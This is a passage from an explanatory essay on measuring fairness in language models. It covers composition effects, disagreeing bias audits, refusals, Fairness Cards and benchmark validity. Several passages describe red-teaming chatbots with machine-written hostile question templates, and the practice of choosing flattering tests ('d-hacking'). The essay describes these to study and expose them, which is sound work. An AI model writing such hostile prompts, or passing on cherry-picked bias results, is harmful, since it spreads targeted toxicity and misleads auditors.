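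Changes to the shared model can also help several uses at once. Eloundou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers train a model towards preferred replies. In the four models and the tasks they examined, measured bias was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this training. The result falls well short of fairness across all uses, and OpenAI was measuring its own products, but it is evidence against the idea that every improvement for one use must harm another.

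### Two fair screens can make an unfair process

Companies often feed the output of one model into another. The combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Suppose an employer screens applicants for qualifications and for steady employment, and each screen on its own passes exactly half of each group. If the same people pass both screens in group A, but passing one is unrelated to passing the other in group B, then half of group A and only a quarter of group B will pass both.

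| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first screen | 50% | 50% |
| Pass the second screen | 50% | 50% |
| Pass both | 50% | 25% |
| Pass at least one | 50% | 75% |

Each screen satisfies demographic parity exactly. If applicants must pass both, group B's selection rate is half of group A's, far below the four-fifths threshold. If passing either is enough, group B's rate is higher than group A's. An auditor who tested the screens separately could not tell which group the combined process favors.

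In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved general results of this kind. In one of their examples, people apply twice and need only one acceptance. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance each time. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. After two applications, 93.75% of group B have been accepted at least once, but only 87.5% of group A. Yet individuals' chances have moved closer together, since those of the weakest applicants rose from 50% to 75%. A group statistic can therefore indicate a new problem even when no two people's chances have moved further apart.

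They also studied tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a job advertiser bids 80% of the time to reach each of two equally qualified people, one of whom is a new parent. A grocery advertiser bids for the new parent 60% of the time and for the other person 10% of the time, and it always wins when both advertisers bid. The new parent sees the job advertisement 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8), and the other person sees it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Each advertiser may have behaved fairly by the standards of its own task.

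In Dwork and Ilvento's simple repair for this case, the platform picks one advertiser at random and lets only that one decide whether to bid. If the choice is a fair coin flip, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time, but more slots stay empty. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that parts that look unfair can form a fair system, so testing the parts alone can make a fair system look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

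Anthis and colleagues see composition, the combining of models into larger systems, as another reason to give up on a fair general-purpose model. ChatGPT, for example, has passed requests to a separate image generator, and in 2024 outsiders struggled to work out how a text request to Google's Gemini had led to its controversial historical pictures. Mathematically, certifying a model as fair does not guarantee that every product built on it will be fair, but an auditor can still test the finished product from end to end.

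### Agents arguing over hospital beds

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) offers a more hopeful case of composition. In its experiment, two language-model agents debated how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight invented patients. Software gave one agent passages from a work of moral philosophy, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other agent had either no ethical guidance or instructions to favour patients who were white, male, young and well-off. The experiment comprised 600 three-round debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six philosophies and two kinds of opponent.

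Chaki and colleagues report that in several cases neither agent's opening proposal was ethically adequate, but the allocation the agents finally agreed on met fairness criteria that neither would have reached alone. This fits Dwork and Ilvento's finding that seemingly unfair components can be combined into a fair system. Chaki and colleagues conclude that auditors should evaluate the whole system instead of each agent.

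The published scores give the claim only limited support, because they rate each agent's final proposal separately and not a joint one. One score is the share of needs met for the worst-off patient, counting a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource. On this score, the final proposals of the agent with Rawls's text averaged 0.67 against the neutral opponent and 0.59 against the biased one, so the biased opponent may have lowered its score. The biased agent's proposals averaged 0.06, which gives little sign that it was persuaded.

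The paper's appendix also describes a debate in which the guided agent's score for the worst-off patient fell from 0.50 in its first proposal to 0.25 after three rounds. By then it was allocating 50 units of a drug and its opponent 53, when the hospital had 45. Chaki and colleagues link the agents' failure to agree on a fully fair outcome to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. None of those conditions concerns fairness between demographic groups, and allocating more of a drug than the hospital has is a simpler kind of failure.

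### Could a model apply the right rule when told to?

Anthis and colleagues mention a possible way around the problem they describe. A model that follows instructions might eventually follow a general command to apply whatever fairness standard suits the situation, so the provider would not need to build in a single standard. The model's flexibility, which caused the problem, would then help to solve it. They note that Ganguli and colleagues got impressive results on bias benchmarks just by telling models to avoid harmful outputs, but warn that a model enforcing fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

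The triage experiment happens to test this idea, and the results are not encouraging. Rawls held that the worst-off should come first. Yet against the neutral opponent, the agent with Rawls's text scored lower for the worst-off patient (0.67) than the agents with Parfit's essay on giving priority to the disadvantaged (0.74) or Gilligan's book on care (0.70). The agent with Mill's text also scored lower than the one with Parfit's on expected survival, the utilitarian measure. But passages of philosophy are vague instructions, and a more precise one, such as "maximise the smallest share", might have worked better.

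Plainer instructions have also had mixed success. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre workers. It varied 13 kinds of attribute or context and measured how often verdicts flipped and how far scores moved. Prompting the models to be fair showed some potential but did not fully resolve the disparities.

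The triage agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. Newer models follow complicated instructions much better, so a rerun could well turn out differently. But even a model that followed every rule perfectly would need someone to supply the rule, or would have to choose one itself. A regulator might supply it for lending, but it is less clear who would do so for bedtime stories.

### From "dubious" to "impossible"

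The claim grew stronger within weeks and more careful the following year. In their May 2024 workshop paper *Dubious Debiasing*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues mainly argued that nobody could feasibly certify a language model as fair. They acknowledged that some of the problems "are not specific to LLMs" and affect any model used in different populations. They also wrote, only in passing near the end, that a generally fair model was impossible.

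By May 28, the paper had its present title and made what Anthis and colleagues called a "stronger claim", that a language model "cannot achieve fairness even on a single non-trivial metric". The version published in 2025 at ACL, a leading language-technology conference, replaced "cannot achieve" with "intractable", although its conclusion still describes general fairness as impossible. In an added section on limitations, Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that the result of a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions, and that new frameworks designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. They had not measured how far real systems could partly satisfy the existing standards.

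"Intractable" is the better word, because much of the argument is about the amount of work. A provider that checked 66 tasks in 50 countries for ten sensitive attributes and every pair of them would have to run 181,500 audits. At 1,000 replies each, that is about 180 million replies, which a large company could probably manage. Deciding what fair treatment means for each of the 3,300 combinations of task and country would be harder.

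Anthis and colleagues still describe evaluation in particular contexts as important and tractable. They want developers to work with the people affected and to support outside researchers. To broaden testing, they suggest using AI to generate test cases, simulate users and grade the answers, but they acknowledge the risk of "bias all the way down".

### The replies

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) give the most direct reply in *Position*. They cite the Anthis paper for the view that no single model is fair in the abstract, and that local rules and user control should replace universal benchmarks. They answer that differences between contexts make standardised reporting more necessary. If a hospital and a bank each adapt the same model, both need comparable evidence of how it behaves in different settings and whether the adaptations create new inequalities.

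Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a document that would accompany a model, a product or a research claim. It would state the intended use, the groups compared, the prompts, the scoring method and how refusals are handled. For a commercial product, it would have to describe the system as users receive it, including its filters and default settings. They admit that a company could game the card by choosing flattering prompts, and that the card would not settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

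The cards do not answer the impossibility argument, since they standardise how a test is described and not how fairness is defined. The two groups are closer than the reply implies, because Anthis and colleagues also want evaluation, provided that it is tied to real uses, and a card could record the use for which a model was tested.

Tang (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, placed models in conversations with other models, varied the participants' identities, and recorded how firmly each model held its position and how readily it accepted another's. Across 8 million transcripts, models treated participants differently depending on their identities, in ways that were stable and distinctive to each model, and these patterns could carry over from one fairness benchmark to another. An auditor might therefore be able to make a general claim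 about how a model treats different identities without claiming that it is fair. But the conversations all started from benchmark questions, so the same patterns might not appear when a model reads résumés or writes stories.

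## Why do bias tests of the same model give opposite results?

Auditors can reach opposite verdicts even when they agree on a model and a kind of bias to measure. Vladimirova and colleagues showed this in 2026 by using several methods to audit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

The researchers asked the model to write about Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women, each working or seeking work as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. They used four prompt families, meaning sets of prompts that ask for the same content in one style: a description of a job applicant, a story, bullet points about an incident at work, and a human-resources (HR) memo assessing the person. They worded each request five ways and ran every prompt at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, with five random seeds (numbers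 that start the software's random draws) at each. This produced 3,200 outputs, or 200 for each group in each family.

A program counted an output as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve words, including "submissive", "fanatical", "emotional" and "quiet". The model failed if more than 5% of the outputs for any group were counted as stereotyped.

| | Job applicant | Story | Work incident | HR memo |
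|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdict at 5% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Highest minus lowest | 6.0 points | 9.5 points | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 13 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 8 |

An auditor who tested only stories would report that the model stereotypes all four groups, while one who tested only HR memos would pass it. The worst-treated group also differs: it is Christian men in the job descriptions and Muslim men in the other three families.

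The 5% rule also doesn't compare groups, so a model that used the listed words equally often about everyone could still fail it. The last two rows, calculated from the published rates, do compare them. Of the four families, the work incidents have the largest gap between groups, and the stories have the ratio closest to 1. Some of the ratios rest on tiny counts, since 0.5% is a single output.

The stories may also fail partly because of their length and genre. They were about 130 words long, compared with 100 to 113 for the other families, and a story can easily mention a quiet office or an emotional farewell. The audit had no prompts that left a person's sex and religion unstated, so it couldn't measure how often words like "quiet" and "emotional" appear anyway.

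### How much of this is chance?

Some of the disagreement is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the auditor collects more outputs. The HR memos passed because 8 of the 200 about Muslim men contained a listed word. With so few, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 2% to 8%. For job descriptions of Christian men the count was 13, and the plausible range is 4% to 11%. The opposite verdicts on these two families could therefore be luck. The story rate for Muslim men, at 18% to 29%, is clearly higher than the memo rate. (These ranges are somewhat too narrow, because each set of 200 outputs came from only 20 different prompts.)

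Judging a model by its worst group adds to the problem. Suppose the true rate were 4% for all four groups, so the model should pass. With 200 independent outputs per group, at least one group's measured rate would still exceed 5% about 55% of the time.

Vladimirova and colleagues also ran a smaller test that changed only the seed. The worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, which they present as evidence that chance alone can change a close verdict. Chance can do that, but this test is weak evidence for it. The design gives 32 outputs per group for each seed, so the two rates match 3 and 4 flagged outputs, a difference of only one. Both rates are also above the limit.

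This kind of error is easy to reduce by sampling more outputs. The typical error in a 5% rate falls from about 1.5 percentage points with 200 independent outputs to about 0.15 points with 20,000.

Temperature is different because it is a choice about what to measure. At a temperature of 0.2, all four families fail the 5% rule, but at 0.7, the job descriptions and the memos pass. Generating more outputs would measure each rate more precisely, but it wouldn't help the auditor decide which temperature matters. For a product, the sensible choice is the temperature its users get.

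In a test of a chat model from the French company Mistral, one answer's lead over the other disappeared at a higher temperature, though the researchers report this as a similar reversal. They told the model that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked travelling, then asked it to guess which of them was the manager. In 50 replies at the low temperature, it chose Elena 25 times and Philippe 13 times. In 50 replies at the higher one, it chose Elena 13 times and Philippe 14 times, a difference too small to show a reversal.

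### Wording

Identical prompts can produce different answers, so an auditor who rewords a question has to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of asking again. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) did this by asking eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five phrasings of the question with the same meaning and a temperature of zero. On average, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once across any three phrasings, and 6.3% changed when the same phrasing was sent three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

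Changing the wording still moved each model's bias score by between 5 and 14 points across the five phrasings. The ranking of the models was much steadier, and GPT-OSS 20B was the least biased under every phrasing. Changing the format of the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four types of test, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once, and in five of those the reversal was too clear to put down to chance.

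Other studies give mixed evidence. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) builds on BBQ, a widely used test that asks about two people when the text does not reveal the answer, and records how often a model picks the person a stereotype would suggest. Rewording the English prompts moved GPT-4.1-mini's bias score from 0.264 to 0.475, where zero means no lean either way. The direction of the bias never changed, but in Bangla one model went from the least biased of three to the most biased. The software that ran the model also differed, which may explain part of that change. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) tested whether compressing models to save memory made them more biased. For many of the models, it did with some prompts but not with others.

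*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had a more stable result. Its main finding was that details of a person's identity shifted models' decisions in moral dilemmas against that person more often than in their favour. The researchers tried three new wordings on six models, and the pattern held in 16 of the 18 combinations. A large, one-directional effect can apparently persist when the prompts are reworded, even if its size changes.

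Some rewordings change the question being put to the model. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked models for the first word that came to mind on hearing a physical description, such as long hair, and then reworded the prompt to ask for the first "gendered pronoun". They found that prompts that mentioned gender or looked more like a test made models favour "they" over "he". In most of the six models, such changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Small changes of this kind to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias.

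If several wordings of a prompt are interchangeable, an auditor can treat them as a sample and reduce the error by using more of them. This doesn't work for a story and an HR memo, or for a prompt that mentions gender and one that doesn't, because averaging their results would mix answers to different questions.

### Refusals

Many auditors discard refusals as missing data. Suppose a system receives 100 requests about each of two groups, and refuses 10 about group A and 60 about group B.

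| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 60 |
| Answered with a stereotype | 9 | 4 |
| Answered without one | 81 | 36 |

If the auditor excludes refusals, the stereotype rate is 10% for both groups and the system looks fair. If the auditor includes them, the rates are 9% for group A and 4% for group B, so group A appears to be treated worse. But 81 of the requests about group A got a usable answer, compared with 36 of those about group B, so by this measure group B appears to be treated worse. Testing more requests would not settle which figure to report.

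Models refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for harmful text from an existing dataset, such as one for an essay on why some group should not hold important jobs, and inserted 41 groups into each. They tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Among religions, the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often for Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always one of the three groups with the most refusals, while the models consistently refused less often for Americans, Canadians and the French. The differences were significant for every combination of model and attribute except GPT-4o and gender.

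These requests were all harmful, so refusing them protected the group, whereas refusing a request for career advice would have denied someone help. An auditor therefore has to report refusals separately and state what the requests were for. Refusals cannot explain the Qwen results, because that model refused almost nothing.

### Automatic scorers and human raters

The word list in the Qwen audit is crude, but it gives the same result every time and anyone can inspect it. A language model used as a judge can recognise a stereotype that contains none of the twelve words, but its errors are harder to see. Gan and colleagues had three models judge whether an explanation endorsed a stereotype. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the majority verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time, rising to 91% when all three models agreed.

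Testing more outputs doesn't reduce this kind of error. A judge that mislabels one explanation in four will have the same error rate over a million explanations. Having people label a random sample helps more, because the auditor can then estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it.

Results also depend on which part of the reply the auditor scores. Gan and colleagues required models to choose an answer and explain it, and the choice and explanation conflicted in 34% of cases. In nearly all of those, the choice counted as biased and the explanation did not. Forcing a choice may make a model pick a stereotype that its explanation contradicts. Gao and Kreiss found that forced choices also tended to exaggerate the bias in the model's underlying probabilities. This could happen if software always picks the more likely word, since a model that gives "he" a 60% probability and "she"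 40% would then produce "he" every time.

Human raters also disagree. Khorramrouz and Levy had two graduate students sort 500 replies into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and the two agreed closely, but refusals are easy to recognise. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research in which judgments of toxic or biased language varied with the raters' backgrounds and instructions. Hiring more raters evens out individual quirks, but if they all come from one country or profession, it doesn't correct for views they share, and someone still has to decide whose judgment counts.

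### The model or the product?

The Qwen audit tested a downloaded model with no filters and a one-line system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". The near-zero refusal rate was measured in that setup. A company could put the same model behind a filter that blocks any message mentioning religion. If one auditor tested the downloaded model and another tested the company's filtered version, they could publish conflicting results without either making a mistake.

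Which version of a model to test depends on the decision the results will inform. A developer choosing a model to build on needs results for the base model, while a regulator investigating a chatbot needs results for the version the public uses, including its filters and default settings.

### The Fairness Card

The Fairness Card, which Vladimirova and colleagues want attached to models, products and research claims, has eight required fields:

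1. The exact model and version, and how the tested system differs from the one people use.
2. The intended uses, and uses that the results do not cover.
3. The harms in question, and whose perspective defines them.
4. The sensitive attributes tested, including combinations such as sex and religion.
5. The test itself, with its prompts, wordings, temperature, seeds, number of outputs and treatment of refusals.
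6. The scoring method and the reasons for any pass mark.
7. Any mitigation, and what it cost in other respects.
8. Plans for monitoring the system after release.

An academic paper could use a shorter version that mostly covers the test. A company with data it can't release would describe the restrictions and still disclose how it ran the test.

The card for the Qwen audit lists the prompts, seeds, temperatures and scoring rules, and excludes hiring decisions and other versions of Qwen. It also applies the 5% rule to every family, so the model fails overall. This disclosure is already useful because readers could not have learned from a score alone that "quiet" counts as a stereotype, or that the seed result depends on about one output.

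One objection is that a standard form encourages box-ticking and makes disputed measurements look more objective than they are. The researchers reply that the card standardises what people disclose but leaves the definition of fairness open, which makes disagreements visible. This answers the worry about objectivity well, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about box-ticking, since a company can fill in a card accurately and change nothing. To make it harder to present a model flatteringly, they recommend using the same prompt families across versions and reporting uncertainty ranges and results for the worst-treated group.

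Their call for comparable evidence answers the objection that fairness is a local matter. It also applies to systems that adapt to each user, because personalisation could give some people worse access than others. The card's second field also helps answer the objection, since it can link a result to one use.

Another objection is that better reporting doesn't address the causes of the harm, which are biased data and commercial incentives. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that without sound measurement, nobody can tell whether a change to the data reduced bias or just moved it, for instance from stereotypes into refusals. I'd put it less strongly than their title, which calls fairness failure an evaluation problem, because measurement is needed to tell whether a fix worked but doesn't provide one.

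They acknowledge that the card leaves disputes over harm open and does not directly address unfair decisions about jobs or credit, or wider social injustice. It also can't make an audit reproducible if a provider changes its model or filters without notice. Addressing these problems requires incentives and independent scrutiny.

### What the companies report

AI companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Vladimirova and colleagues examined how several system cards and similar reports treat bias. The report on Mixtral, a Mistral model, gives results on BBQ and another benchmark, BOLD. OpenAI's GPT-5 card mentions a BBQ evaluation, while Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro focuses on safety and review processes. The report on DeepSeek's V3 model contains little or nothing about bias.

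OpenAI's system cards are hard to compare with one another on bias. In July 2025, OpenAI reported a BBQ result for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. BBQ records whether a model picks a stereotyped answer to a puzzle about other people. A year later, the bias test in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 was a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", the name the company had used for its study of how ChatGPT treats users with different names. Readers can't convert one result into the other, so they can't tell from the two cards whether bias rose or fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, has no heading about bias in the nine chapters before its assessment of dangerous capabilities, though a result could appear elsewhere.

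Bias scores are safer to compare when they come from the same system card. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and an earlier model, o3, the same BBQ test and found similar scores on the ambiguous questions. Comparing two companies' BBQ scores would require the same prompts, settings and scoring, because rewording alone changed the scores considerably in *BanglaBBQ*.

### Better tests with the same number of answers

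Spreading the same number of questions across more prompt templates can make bias tests much more reliable. Gan and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 audits from answers they had already collected, with 200 answers per model in each audit. When all 200 came from one template, the bias score missed the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 points. When they came from randomly chosen templates, the error fell to 1.9 points, and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 21% to 5%.

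This is strong evidence both that bias testing is possible and that a verdict from one prompt is unreliable. But the researchers chose the 360 templates themselves and gave each type of task or framing equal weight, and real users may ask for quite different things.

Vladimirova and colleagues say their card would be less necessary if large studies found that conclusions stayed stable across prompts, refusals and scorers. Rankings and large effects often persist after rewording, which partly supports such stability, but the evidence on task formats does not support it.

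Someone still has to decide how much each kind of prompt should count. In the Qwen audit, the rates were highest for Muslim men, at 4% for memos and 23% for stories. A product that wrote only these two kinds of text would pass the 5% rule overall only if stories made up less than about 5% of its output. An employer that uses the model only for memos can leave the stories out. The provider of a general-purpose model would need to know what its customers ask for, which would vary by customer.

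## Does passing a bias test predict fair treatment in use?

Sampling more outputs and more prompt templates makes a bias test's results more consistent, or more reliable in social scientists' terms. But a reliable test isn't valid unless it measures what its designers intended. For instance, the word list in the Qwen audit would count a quiet office as a stereotype no matter how many stories the auditor sampled.

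Invalid tests can also be wrong in the same direction every time. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites a finding by Sap and colleagues about toxicity measurements, which score text for abusive language. These measurements flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other content because they ignored dialect. An auditor who used them to compare chatbots could get the same result on every run and wrongly conclude that a chatbot writing in a minority dialect was more hateful.

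### Benchmarks that never said what they measured

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four popular stereotype benchmarks. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs present a language model with contrasting sentences and record which one it gives the higher probability. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to when the answer goes against a stereotype.

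Blodgett and colleagues found in a 2021 study that these benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured. One item connected an exchange student's choice of activities with a liking for Norwegian salmon, and it is hard to say whom either answer would harm. Truong and colleagues list other faults that the study found, including typos, missing words, and pairs that differed in more than one way. This last fault is serious because, if one sentence describes a poor Black man and the other a rich white woman, nobody can tell whether race, sex or money changed the probability.

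Hanna Wallach, who worked on that study, later proposed a way to avoid such problems. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow it from political scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy. It has four levels, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
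2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. It might cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count each comparison of such a group to animals, objects or diseases.
3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting, such as annotators with written guidelines, or a classifier.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Separating the second level from the third helps people locate a mistake. If the definition leaves out slurs, for example, better-trained annotators would not fix the problem, because they would only apply the incomplete definition more accurately. People with no technical background can also argue about a definition much more easily than about a classifier.

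Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The weakest is face validity, which means the test looks reasonable to people who inspect it. Predictive validity is the most useful kind for someone deciding whether to release a product. It means the scores predict something that matters outside the test. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence from one context doesn't carry over to another, so an auditor has to check a test again before using it for a new purpose.

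Truong and colleagues concentrate on the second level. They break a definition of unfairness into three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that should make no difference to it, and the factors that can justify a difference. They then require that

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d).

In this equation, b is the benefit, F is its distribution, d is a level of the justifying factors, and s and s′ are any two groups. The equation means that people with equal claims have equal prospects, whichever group they belong to. If b is an interview and d is whether the applicant is qualified, the equation is equalized odds. If nothing can justify a difference, d drops out and the equation becomes demographic parity.

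They used this scheme to analyse three common measures of stereotyping in generated text. The first counts the words that distinguish descriptions of one group from those of another. The second compares how positive the text is when only the group changes, and the third looks up words in a list that psychologists have rated for emotion. The results are on different scales, so there is no clear way to combine them. Under all three measures, no factor can justify a difference between groups, even when the groups are occupations. In their example of the second measure, a model continues "My friend is a baker and we" with text about having a grand time organising something, which scores 0.97. It continues the same sentence about an accountant with text about hearing about problems, which scores 0.17. The gap is 0.8, but it is unclear how this wrongs accountants. Patronising praise can also score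 as positive.

The scheme makes hidden assumptions explicit, but people still have to settle them. Truong and colleagues believe following it would have prevented the faults they describe. They did not test whether audits designed this way predict harm any better.

### Short answers against long ones

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether a standard benchmark for gender bias predicts results on three tasks closer to what people ask of chatbots. They call such benchmarks "trick tests" because they rely on contrived scenarios. BBQ, for example, includes questions about whether an unnamed boy or girl is better at maths, which few users would ask a chatbot. Yet Google and Anthropic had both presented lower BBQ scores as evidence of less biased models.

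The benchmark gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares how likely the next word is to be a male term ("he", "boy") with how likely it is to be a female one. The researchers used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the realistic tasks, models wrote about the same occupations in three forms: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and a paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts for each combination of model, task and occupation, and used the pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

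They scored every test in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, ignoring its direction. Skew is the average lean towards men. Stereotype is the average lean towards whichever sex is more common in the occupation. Two imaginary models that write only about engineers and nurses show how much these can differ:

| | Engineers who are men | Nurses who are men | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
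|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues then ranked the models on the benchmark and on each task, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark compared with | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
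| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The benchmark correctly identified the least biased of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 in three of the nine comparisons, which is what random guessing would achieve. It did not identify the least biased of all the models in any of the nine.

The second result sounds worse than it is. The comparison included only seven of the study's nine models, because two companies did not release the word probabilities that the benchmark requires. Nine random picks from seven models would also all be wrong about a quarter of the time. The study also chose winners in an odd way. It counted the lowest score as the least biased even when that score was negative, so on skew, a model that made nearly everyone a woman would have beaten one with an even split.

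The study also covered only seven models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues rightly conclude only that there isn't yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias. This lack of evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who cites a benchmark score as reassurance.

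The realistic tasks did not predict one another either. Their correlations, averaged over the three scores, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. These low correlations are probably not due to a shortage of text. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the typical sampling error in skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so chance would change the models' rankings only if their scores were very close. A company whose model passes a bias test on bedtime stories has therefore learned little about bias in the user profiles the model writes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, which shares three authors with this study, similarly argues that people should judge fairness separately for each use.

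Even the realistic tasks only approximated real use, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and nobody measured whether the stories affected any child. The models date from 2022 to early 2024, so newer ones might give more consistent results.

One possible reason that simple tests predict poorly is that their form changes the answers, as Gao and Kreiss found with pronouns. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model would give the same answers in ordinary use, though the finding doesn't show that a model recognises a bias test and behaves better because of it.

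### Four ways to pass and still discriminate

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments to show how a company could follow a common testing method and approve the wrong system. The résumé summaries for "John Harris" and "Diego Hernandez" came from the first experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 250 résumés for a social worker's job in New York, with no names or other signs of race. They then made four copies of each, using typically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small language models summarised all 1,000 résumés. Another model, Llama 3 70B, acted as the hiring manager and scored each summary from 1 to 10. Candidates who scored 9 or more got an interview.

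An auditor checking summary quality would have approved Llama 2 7B because it had the highest average score on the overlap measure ROUGE and, as with every model, the groups' scores differed by no more than 0.02. But when the simulated manager used Llama's summaries, it interviewed white applicants about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés. With summaries from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the largest gap was under two points.

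The researchers also checked whether the manager was reacting to the names rather than the summaries. When they had Llama 2 summarise the résumés without names and then added the names back, interview rates ranged from 36.4% to 38.4%. That two-point gap suggests most of the original gap came from the summaries.

A five-point gap is only about 13 people out of 250. If the interview rates were close to those in the name-free run, the gap would also have been small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The experiment is good evidence that equal summary scores do not guarantee equal interview rates, but we can infer little from it about how large the gap would be with human managers.

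Zollo and colleagues suggest a better set of measures for this purpose. They measure how positive each summary is, how long it is, and whether it uses words that suggest emotional intelligence or reliability. Gemma did better than Llama 2 on all of them. But the researchers already knew which model had produced the smaller gap, so the new measures still need to be tested on models whose results nobody has seen.

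The second experiment used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, and the researchers inserted the word "women" and sent the questions to four chatbots. An attack counted as successful if an automatic scorer gave any sentence in the reply a toxicity of at least 0.2. Llama 3 8B looked the most biased of the four chatbots across all seven sets of questions, but the least biased when only the questions written by Mistral 7B were used.

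Llama 3's settings may explain some of its poor results. The researchers ran it at a temperature of 1.2, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the others, and they told every chatbot that it could be negative. Neither fact explains why the ranking changed depending on who wrote the questions, since each chatbot kept the same settings throughout.

A company that can choose among such tests can pick one that suggests low bias even though the result won't hold in use. Black, Gillis and Hall called this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, in a 2024 paper on which Zollo and colleagues build. Suppose a biased model has a 20% chance of passing any one red-team test. If a team tries seven independent tests and reports the best result, the chance that it can report a pass is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. D-hacking can also happen unintentionally, when a team revises its test during development and stops once the results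 look sensible.

In the third experiment, the researchers took 1,000 hostile questions from each of two attack-writing models, aimed them at gay people, and put zero, one, three or five exchanges about school maths or medicine before each question. Gemma 2 9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma 2 2B when the question came alone, but more discriminatory when it followed other exchanges. The size of the effect varied with the subject of the conversation and the attack-writing model. Because the two Gemma models again ran at different temperatures, the experiment is a poor guide to which is better, but it does show that a test without prior conversation can rank models in the wrong order.

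The fourth experiment changed a setting that users control. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs of a white, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic woman, with 128 images of each. They varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt, from 3 to 13, and had a classifier score how sexualised the images were. At 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the score for Hispanic women was far higher, while the others barely moved. An auditor who tested only at 3 would have missed the problem. (The classifier might itself treat the groups differently, but if that were the whole explanation, the gap should have appeared at 3 as well.)

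### Equal on average, unequal in every job

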